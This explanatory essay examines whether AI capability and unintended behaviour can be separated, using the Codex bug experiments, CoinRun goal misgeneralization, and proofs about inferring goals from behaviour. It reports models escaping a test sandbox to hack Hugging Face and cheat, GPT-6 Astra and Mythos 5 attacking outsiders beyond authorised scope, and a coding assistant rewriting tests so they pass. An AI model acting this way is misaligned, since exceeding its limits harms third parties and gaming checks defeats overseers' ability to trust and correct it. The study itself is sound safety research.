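# Separating capability from unintended behaviour as sources of AI risk

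## Capability, intended behaviour, and what separating them would mean

AI systems can cause harm in two broad ways. Someone may misuse a system's dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in a hospital's computers. Or a system may do something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as deleting files it was told to tidy. The same event can involve both. Researchers, companies and regulators now treat dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour as separate categories, and many of their conclusions depend on the assumption that one can define, measure and change the two separately.

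The assumption needs examining because of how developers build these systems. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules by hand, so the line that caused an error can in principle be found. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards. Large language models, which now write software and operate computers as well as producing text, first learn to imitate large amounts of human writing. Developers then use feedback to push them towards answers that seem more helpful. The same process produces both skills and habits, and nobody specifies either line by line.

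### The basic terms

*Capability* means what a system can do when given good enough prompts, tools and incentives to show it. Ordinary use can fail to reveal an ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or extra training (fine-tuning) to bring out a system's best performance.

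A system's *affordances* are the tools, permissions and access it has while in use. They can change what the system is able to do without changing what it has learned. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions network scanning tools, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to secretly copy its own weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) to an outside computer.

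*Intended behaviour* is what the developer or the legitimate user wants the system to do in a given situation. *Unintended behaviour* is any departure from that, whatever the cause, and includes misreading a question as well as lying. *Propensity* is how likely a system is to act in a certain way in a given kind of situation, when it is able to. For example, a customer-service chatbot can usually swear but has very little propensity to do so.

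*Misalignment* is unintended behaviour that comes from what the system is disposed to pursue, not from inability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Carter Musheno uses a broader definition in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a pair of explainers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He counts any divergence from what developers or users intended, including a model advising someone to walk to the car wash to avoid the traffic. That model has probably failed to understand that the car has to get there too, so on the narrower definition its advice is unintended behaviour but not misalignment.

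*Misuse* is harm that a person causes by using the system for a harmful purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that the system may be working exactly as its developer designed it when this happens. The paper also warns that most real risks will combine several causes.

Some other terms come from testing. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing the intended task. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards.

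### Four combinations

If capability and intended behaviour are different things, all four combinations of them should be possible, and everyday examples are easy to find.

| | Intended behaviour | Unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | A translation system turns a letter into flawless German, as its developer meant it to. The customer is a fraudster and the letter is bait. | A coding assistant, told to get a program through its tests, rewrites the tests so that the program passes. |
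| **Low capability** | A phone keyboard suggests the next word of a text message. | An early chatbot threatens to blackmail and hack a user, with no means of doing either. |

The fraudster's letter shows that an AI system can contribute to harm without misbehaving. The developer wanted the system to translate letters, nothing in this letter reveals its purpose, and the translation is useful for fraud because it is good. The threatening chatbot is a real case from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its messages were misaligned in the sense that nobody intended them, but they could do little more than alarm people. The same tendency would be more dangerous in a system that had access to email accounts and was skilled at breaking into them.

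A July 2026 incident resembled the coding assistant case on a much larger scale. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of their hacking skills had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as a case of both risks at once. The break-in happened only because the models were capable enough to carry it out and did not keep to the exercise.

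The table simplifies "high" capability, which depends on the task and on who is using the system. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself, which requires materials and practical skill as well as written advice.

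### How the division entered testing

The distinction took its present form in AI evaluation with a paper by Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They proposed two kinds of test for the risk of extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Dangerous capability evaluations* measure how far a model is able to cause such harm. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. *Alignment evaluations* measure how far a model has the propensity to cause such harm. Signs of this propensity include pursuing goals that no developer or user supplied, seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

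Shevlane and colleagues consider capability first. They say developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need, among other things, evidence that it behaves well. They expected this evidence to be harder to obtain than evidence of capability, because a model must behave well across many different settings. One successful break-in shows that a model can break in, but a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

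They left out models that perform important tasks incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness already address that problem. A simple mistake therefore falls outside both of their categories, even though it is unintended.

This division was still in use in 2026, when CSIS's first explainer covered misalignment, which concerns whether a model will behave as intended. The second explainer covers dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model enables a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish.

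Some items, such as deception, are still hard to classify as either capability or behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues list deception as a capability, meaning the skills a deceiver needs, such as constructing believable falsehoods and predicting their effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes deception in its table of capabilities, but describes it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A stage actor can have much of the skill without being in the habit of deceiving people. A test that records only how often a model deceives people therefore measures some mixture of its skill at deception and its tendency to deceive.

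### Three senses of separation

The claim that capability and behaviour are separable can be understood in three senses. They are separable *by definition* if the concepts merely differ, so that a statement about what a system can do leaves open what it tends to do. They are *statistically* separable if they vary independently across models, so that knowing how capable a model is does not help predict how well it behaves. They are separable *under intervention* if someone can change one without changing the other.

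Driving shows how the first can hold without the others. Skill and recklessness are different concepts, since an expert can speed and a nervous beginner can keep to the limit. In *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız (2022) measured the two separately in a survey of 1,058 drivers in Finland, nearly all aged 18 to 25. The drivers rated their own skills and reported how often they had committed various faults in the past year. The survey distinguished errors and lapses, which were involuntary, from violations, which were deliberate departures from a rule or from safe practice and could be aggressive or not.

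Skill and recklessness were correlated among these drivers. Those who rated their car handling more highly reported slightly fewer errors (a correlation of −0.13, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) and more violations, both ordinary (0.30) and aggressive (0.34). Even the correlation of 0.34 means that self-rated handling skill accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in reported aggressive violations, leaving most of it unexplained.

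Separation under intervention, here raising drivers' skill without reducing their caution, also looks doubtful. Drivers who had driven more kilometres rated their handling higher and their safety skills, such as driving carefully and staying calm, lower. If practice causes both differences, the obvious way to raise a driver's skill also reduces caution. The survey cannot establish this because it compared different people at one time and relied on self-reports. A confident temperament might also raise both drivers' self-ratings and their speed.

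Sex also complicates the result, because men rated their handling higher and reported more violations. Controlling for sex, in a partial correlation calculated from the published figures, lowers the correlation between handling and ordinary violations from 0.30 to about 0.22. A common cause can make two traits correlate across a population even if changing one would not affect the other. A correlation across AI models therefore does not establish what will happen when a developer retrains one of them.

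Even by definition, capability and propensity are not fully separate, because propensity refers to situations in which the system is able to act. A model that cannot write a working computer virus has no measurable propensity to write one. Its record of never writing one is not evidence about what a more capable successor would do.

### Two hard cases

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. It is misuse when the person who wrote it means harm, but the system's answer is also unintended behaviour, because the developer trained the system to refuse such requests. Shevlane and colleagues include resistance to malicious users among the things that alignment evaluations should look for, whereas *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers jailbreak resistance under misuse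 because it groups risks by the remedies they need.

A successful jailbreak is both misuse and unintended behaviour, because "misuse" describes what a person did with the system, while "unintended behaviour" compares the system's conduct with what its developer wanted. The fraudster's letter was only misuse. Assigning every incident to just one category would therefore leave out part of what happened in a jailbreak. It may also be unclear why the system failed to refuse. If the attacker hid the request inside a story and the system did not recognise it, the failure was at least partly due to a lack of ability. If the system recognised the request and complied anyway, its propensity to refuse was too weak.

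A confident false answer is harder to classify because its cause is uncertain. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a small local bridge opened, and it gives a precise but wrong year. The chatbot may lack the information. It may also have a habit of guessing, which training can instil by rewarding answers that sound sure. CSIS mentions both possibilities. It classes such *hallucinations* as ordinary reliability errors, but elsewhere it attributes confident answers to unanswerable questions to feedback that rewards the wrong thing. An experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the idea that feedback can have this effect. The feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at producing correct answers.

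A system often gives a wrong date only because it does not know the right one and guesses instead of saying so. But it may also have learned a wrong date from its training data and have no sign that it is wrong. Better knowledge reduces the number of questions a system cannot answer, while changing what training rewards affects how it responds to those that remain.

### What depends on the answer

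If developers can improve models' behaviour as capability rises, the better behaviour might offset the added danger. But if greater capability brings new kinds of unwanted behaviour, offsetting the danger becomes harder, and any formula that multiplies capability and unwanted behaviour as independent quantities will be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit unwanted behaviours that their feedback mistakenly rewards. This is a reason to doubt that better behaviour will offset the danger, but it does not rule out preventing the problem with better training.

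Making an AI system behave as intended may increase the risk of misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as future AI agents with general intelligence. They argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although approaches that avoid this are possible in principle.

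Whether a risk comes from a system's capability or from unintended behaviour also determines which tests a developer has to run. The distinction has some legal weight now that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an argument from inability, which is that the system could not cause severe harm even if it were trying to. If capability tests have brought out the system's full ability, they can support this argument alone, without evidence about how the system is disposed to behave. Google DeepMind considered the argument appropriate for the models of April 2025 and warned that it might soon stop applying. Once it does, a developer needs evidence that the system is pursuing its intended goals, or that supervisors would notice and stop a harmful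 action in time.

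## Telling inability from unwanted behaviour in a single failure

The argument from inability concerns a whole system, but whenever a system gets something wrong, we can also ask whether it was unable to do better or was able to and did something else. A developer can often fix inability with more training or a larger model, but if the system has an unwanted habit, a larger model may only do the wrong thing more skilfully. Two early experiments, one on a model that writes computer code and one on a program that plays a video game, established the usual way to tell these cases apart.

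### A criterion with two conditions

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. In an appendix, they looked for problems that would not improve, and might get worse, as such models became more capable. They started with an informal definition from earlier work, which says that a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is unclear to what extent a language model intends anything, they replaced intention with conditions they could test experimentally.

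Suppose a model produces output B when the user would have preferred output A. The model is misaligned if it is:

1. capable of producing A instead, and
2. capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A user may want spelling mistakes in a story written as if by a six-year-old, but not in a job application. A model that misspells the application is misaligned by this criterion only if it can spell the words and can tell the two requests apart. Chen and colleagues offered these conditions as sufficient for misalignment, so a model could be misaligned without meeting them. Using the criterion to sort failures requires a stricter reading, in which any failure that does not meet both conditions is attributed to inability.

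A model counts as capable here even if its ability appears only under elicitation, provided that the technique draws on an existing ability rather than adding one. Any fine-tuning must therefore use far less data than the original training did. Researchers can also infer an ability from performance on another task. A model that translates German contracts accurately must be able to read German, even if it ignores instructions written in German.

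Whether a failure counts as inability or misalignment also depends on which output was wanted. A chatbot that never learned when the local bridge opened, and guesses wrongly, could not have given the right year, but it could have said "I don't know". If that was the wanted answer, the guess is misalignment provided the chatbot could tell that it was guessing, which tests of honesty try to establish.

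### Codex and the buggy examples

Codex learned to continue code the way similar code continues in its training data. Chen and colleagues therefore expected it to follow confused code with more confused code, even when it could write better. They tested this on 158 short programming problems, each with a description of what the program should do and automatic tests to check whether it does.

For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution containing a subtle bug, such as a single mistyped character or a count that is off by one. Such code usually runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer. They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems after three other problems with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

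Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, even though the problems were the same. Chen and colleagues therefore took the score after correct examples as evidence of what Codex could do, and the shortfall after buggy examples as a failure to do it. The added instruction reduced the shortfall a little but did not remove it. Even with no examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of.

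The evidence for the second condition was thinner. Chen and colleagues assumed that a developer could easily fine-tune Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code, and concluded from this that it was capable of telling when a user wanted correct code. The assumption is plausible, but they did not test it.

The gap between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size, which suggested to Chen and colleagues that making models larger would not solve the problem. But some growth is to be expected even if larger models are no more prone to copy bugs, because they solve more problems to begin with. In the paper's main test, the 300-million-parameter version of Codex solved 13.2% of problems at the first attempt, and the 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8%. If buggy examples halved both success rates, the gap would be about 7 percentage points for the smaller model and 14 for the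 larger.

Chen and colleagues raised a more basic objection themselves. A prompt full of subtle bugs might be so unlike the training data that Codex can't write good code after it, in which case the bad code would reflect inability rather than unwanted behaviour. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to be of common kinds.

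The reply makes it less likely that the prompts were unfamiliar to Codex, but it doesn't show that Codex could write correct code after them. A more direct check would be to fine-tune the model briefly on examples in which correct code follows buggy code, then test it on new problems. If a few examples closed the gap, Codex probably had the ability before fine-tuning.

The criterion is also hard to apply to a single wrong answer because Codex produces different programs each time it runs, so its ability on a given problem is a matter of degree. With one attempt per problem it solved 28.8%, but with 100 attempts it produced at least one correct program for 70.2%. For two of the problems printed in the paper, the chances that a single attempt would pass were 0.17 and 0.005. If one success in 200 attempts is enough to make a model "capable", nearly every failure meets the first condition. The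 experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing success rates over many problems, so it can show that buggy prompts cause additional errors, but not which errors they caused.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

In the video game CoinRun, a failed run can itself contain evidence of ability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the game to study reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The computer-generated training levels varied widely, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

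The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The trained agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. During training, running to the end and running to the coin had always earned the same reward, so the agent had no chance to learn the difference. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal its developers did not intend.

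"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" sorts the CoinRun agent's failures by outcome. It counts a failure as one of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end. An agent that runs the full length of a level has shown most of the skill needed to collect a coin halfway along it. A faulty program from Codex gives no comparable evidence that the model could have written a correct one.

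The sorting is still imperfect. Langosco and colleagues measured deaths on levels with the coin in its usual place and missed coins on levels with the coin moved, so the two rates come from different runs. A coin on an awkward ledge may also be harder to collect than one beside the end wall, even though both are accessible, so some of the missed coins could reflect a lack of skill.

The researchers trained agents on different mixtures of levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and raising that share helped more. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than a blind agent would, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced its behaviour.

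Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs and testing on 1,000 games. They also found that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level ran past coins placed elsewhere. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it probably collected coins only by accident. But an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

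These results show that collecting a coin in the middle of a level is not hard to learn. They are weaker evidence about what the original agent could do, because the successful agents had trained on varied levels from the start. Showing that the original agent already had the ability would require retraining it and finding that it learned much faster than an untrained agent.

"Running to the end" is also only a rough description of what the agent had learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

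### Making the definition more precise

Langosco and colleagues expressed the distinction mathematically as a comparison of two probabilities. Let τ be a *trajectory*, meaning everything the system does in one run. The first probability, p_agent(τ), is the chance of seeing that trajectory from a system that pursues some goal, averaged over the goals it might have:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over all the possible goals R,

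where η(R) is how likely goal R was thought to be beforehand. The other, p_device(τ), is the chance of seeing the same trajectory from a system that follows a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over possible rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new situation and, on average, p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ).

This was tried in a small grid maze, where both quantities could be calculated. One simulated walker went reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another had learned only one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and its probability was 0.07. In a large environment the calculation quickly becomes impossible, and it is hard to say beforehand how likely each goal is.

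Unlike the Codex criterion, this definition doesn't require the system to be capable of the intended task. A system could therefore meet it by pursuing the wrong goal because it is unable to achieve the right one. To exclude such cases, Shah and colleagues added a requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Under their definition of capability, adapted from Chen and colleagues, a system is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. They also extended the definition from reinforcement learning to any system that learns.

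In one experiment, the same agent showed both inability and unwanted behaviour. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a partner who knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe the penalties. With this partner, it scored much lower than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

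Another of their examples resembles the Codex experiment. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sums that each contained two unknown quantities. In every example the computer asked for the unknowns and then gave the answer. When they asked it for 6 + 2, Gopher asked for the value of 6 and, once told, correctly answered 8, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. The instructions described a computer that answers once it has all the values, but the examples had more effect.

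Shah and colleagues dropped the second Codex condition, that the system can tell what is wanted, and this affects how the CoinRun failure is classified. The agent had only ever seen coins at the end of the level, so it had no information about whether its developers cared about the coin or the end. One could reasonably say that its training never specified the goal, and that it did nothing contrary to what it had learned. It still misgeneralized under Shah and colleagues' definition, which compares its behaviour with what the developers intended, whether or not it could have worked that out.

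### An attack that nobody requested

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, have since tested much more capable systems. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. The instructions listed the networks that the model was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. The researchers recorded whether the model then attacked outsiders unconnected with the exercise. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the safeguards that normally block such behaviour switched off.

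According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

If Astra completed an attack, the run easily meets the first Codex condition, because the wanted output could be a report that the model had not solved the exercise, and Astra can certainly write one. The second condition is less clear, because the original instructions did not say that anything off the list was forbidden. Souly and colleagues therefore added a sentence saying this to the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

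The extra sentence did not make the attack harder to carry out, so the drop in attacks must come from a change in what Astra was disposed to do. The four remaining attacks are the clearest cases of misalignment, because Astra was able to stop and had been told plainly what was wanted. Astra may have misread the rules in many of the other 26, but not necessarily in all of them, because it sometimes attacked after writing in its reasoning that the target was out of bounds.

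Researchers can also test the second condition by asking the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, did this after an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside an AISI exercise. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added evidence to the model's working notes that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

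After about four such edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even after 16 edits, it carried on with the attack in every run. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers left Astra out of this comparison because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation.

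These answers are better evidence than the assumption Chen and colleagues had to make, because they show directly that a model can draw the distinction. They do not show that it did so while it was attacking. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The Codex criterion treats a model that ignored the distinction the same way as one that did not think of it, although the two may need different remedies.

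### Attempts and successes

It is tempting to read the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% as an increase in OpenAI's models' willingness to attack outsiders. But completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. In the Codex experiment, a lack of ability would excuse a failure. Here it would hide one, because a model that tries to attack and fails counts the same in the total as a model that never tries. The total is a product of two rates:

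completion rate = attempt rate × success rate among attempts

The same totals can therefore arise in very different ways. The attempt and success rates in this table are invented, but each row reproduces AISI's totals.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol: attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: successes among attempts | GPT-6 Astra: attempts | GPT-6 Astra: successes among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only willingness differs** | 9% | 70% | 41.7% | 70% |
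| **Only skill differs** | 50% | 12.6% | 50% | 58.4% |
| **Astra is less willing but more skilled** | 63% | 10% | 36.5% | 80% |

If Astra differed from the older model only in willingness, OpenAI's training would have made its behaviour much worse. If Astra were less willing but more skilled, training would have improved its behaviour, but its greater skill would have made it more dangerous overall. The number of completed attacks and the need to contain the model would be the same in both cases, but a developer would draw opposite conclusions about whether its alignment training was working.

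AISI's own report partly separates the two rates. Souly and colleagues divided an attack into stages and plotted how many runs reached each one. The share of runs in which a model took any step against an outsider is closer to an attempt rate than the share in which it finished the attack. However, the early stages take some skill too. Runs often stopped partway because the model repeatedly failed at a step or ran out of budget, so Souly and colleagues describe their totals as lower bounds. A weaker model may also never think of the attack, which would look like good behaviour.

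There is separate evidence that Astra is far more skilled than Sol. AISI explicitly instructed the models to break into a simulated company network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions several limits on the result, including that there were no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The difference is so large that Sol and Astra are unlikely to be equally successful at the unrequested attack. The tasks were different, though, so the result doesn't give a success rate for that attack.

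The evidence on willingness is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that in the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, whereas the older models never asked. But the only reply it could receive was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra system card that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from such results. Simulation awareness also complicates AISI's comparison, since Astra seems to have remarked on signs of a simulation more often than the older models and sometimes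 gave them as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the rise in attacks to this.

So the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% shows that Astra completes more unrequested attacks in these conditions, but not that it is more inclined to attempt them. To find out, AISI could instruct both models to carry out the same simulated attack and record how often each succeeds. If Sol succeeded in about 13% of those runs and Astra in about 58%, skill alone could explain the difference. If both succeeded in about 70%, the difference would have to come from willingness. This comparison requires a measure of ability that does not depend on willingness, and a model that held back when told to attack would appear less skilled than it is. Chen and colleagues also needed such a measure, and used Codex's score after correct examples.

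## Why behaviour alone does not reveal goal and competence

The Codex and CoinRun experiments each relied on an assumption about either the system's goal or its ability. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot work out both from behaviour without further assumptions, even if the observer knows what the system would do in every situation.

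In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program estimates what a person wants from what they do, often so that a machine can help them get it. Most such methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning too few steps ahead, so the program has to estimate both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

### One policy, three explanations

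A *policy*, π, assigns an action to every situation. A *reward function*, R, represents the agent's goal by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if p(R) = π.

The reward function corresponds to what a system is disposed to pursue. The planner corresponds only roughly to the system's capability, because it also includes habits such as rushing, which a developer might prefer to call a propensity.

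Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to buy train tickets as cheaply as possible, and the assistant can choose between a morning train and an evening train. The morning ticket costs more on Monday, and the evening ticket costs more on Tuesday. The assistant buys the more expensive ticket both times. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| | Goal (R) | Way of choosing (p) | Purchases if it chose perfectly |
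|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled spender** | 1 for the dearer ticket, −1 for the cheaper | Takes the ticket with the highest score | The dearer tickets, as now |
| **Backwards saver** | −1 for the dearer ticket, 1 for the cheaper | Takes the ticket with the lowest score | The cheaper tickets |
| **List-follower** | 0 for every ticket | Follows a list: Monday morning, Tuesday evening | Any tickets, since all score the same |

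The company would call the skilled spender misaligned and the backwards saver incompetent. Better planning would fix the backwards saver but not the skilled spender. Yet their purchases are identical, and watching for another year would not help tell them apart, because all three explanations can be extended to any list of prices. The backwards saver sounds absurd only because of what we already believe about agents, not because of any evidence in the purchases.

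Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Other ambiguities in inferring goals are less serious. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, so an observer does not need to detect it. If an agent acts optimally, an observer who cannot choose between two goals after watching it in one environment may be able to do so by watching it in others. When the agent's competence is also unknown, more environments may not help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that discusses the paper, points out that two theories with the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever data arrive.

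This ambiguity matters to anyone who has to act on an inferred goal. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not taking the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and others had proved for a related problem: whatever a helper does, there is some possible goal for which its regret is at least half the maximum. If the right ticket scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1, a helper that buys the wrong ticket loses 2 points, and one that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, which is half the maximum.

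### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. We can define "simple" precisely using *description length*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. A million ones in a row have a short description length, because a program can print "1" a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a long one, because the program has to contain nearly the whole list. One common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit of description length.

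Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference does not get rid of the strange explanations. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy can be turned into the policy with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But the list-follower explanation is hardly longer than the policy, since it only adds "ignore the reward function" and a reward of zero. If K stands for description length, then

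K(list-follower) ≤ K(any other explanation) + c,

where c is the small cost of the extra instructions. The same holds for an agent whose only goal is to do whatever the policy dictates, and for a version of that agent with both the goal and the way of choosing reversed.

Reversal also works on the true explanation, whatever it is. If we change the sign of every reward and add an instruction for the planner to change it back before choosing, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by a few bits at most. A few bits could still make one explanation many times more probable than the other, but which one is more probable may depend on details such as whether the programming language has a command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

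Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the strange ones, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A true account of a person's goals and failings would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The list-follower explanation needs no such details because it treats nothing as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that behaviour alone doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. People disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

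These arguments show that the true explanation is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too. If human behaviour comes from goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, then describing those may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Suppose the list-follower explanation takes 1,000,100 bits. The proofs are consistent with a true explanation of 1,000,000 bits, which would be simpler, and with one of 1,050,000 bits, which would be more complex.

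A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, raised a similar objection, that the submitted draft assumed without justification that the true explanation remains complex even when the policy is known. The reviewer also wanted a limit on the constant in the proofs, because "close to the shortest" means little if the constant is large. After a reply from Armstrong and Mindermann, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the result on regret. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments.

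### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes the observer's task easier by assuming that they know the whole policy and exactly how the environment responds to each action. Two other assumptions make the task harder. The observer sees which action the agent takes in each situation, but not the process that leads to it, and every planner counts as possible, including one that always does the worst thing for its own goal.

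The results on simplicity also hold only for programming languages in which operations such as changing a sign take little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem, because following the list takes hardly any longer than computing the policy.

We can still predict behaviour despite the theorem, since all three explanations of the ticket assistant predict the same purchases. The theorem also does not show that agents lack goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods of inferring rewards work well on many well-specified problems.

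Although the paper is about people, the proofs apply to any agent with a policy, including an AI system. The conjecture is harder to extend to AI systems because the arguments for it come from human psychology. An agent trained to win a simple game, for example, might have a goal and a planner that are both short to describe.

They propose adding *normative assumptions*, which observation alone cannot supply, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We make such assumptions constantly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what someone else wants, or that a third person is being foolish, must share some of them. Even the judgement that the CoinRun agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal depends on assuming that it wasn't trying to reach the coin and failing in a perfectly regular way.

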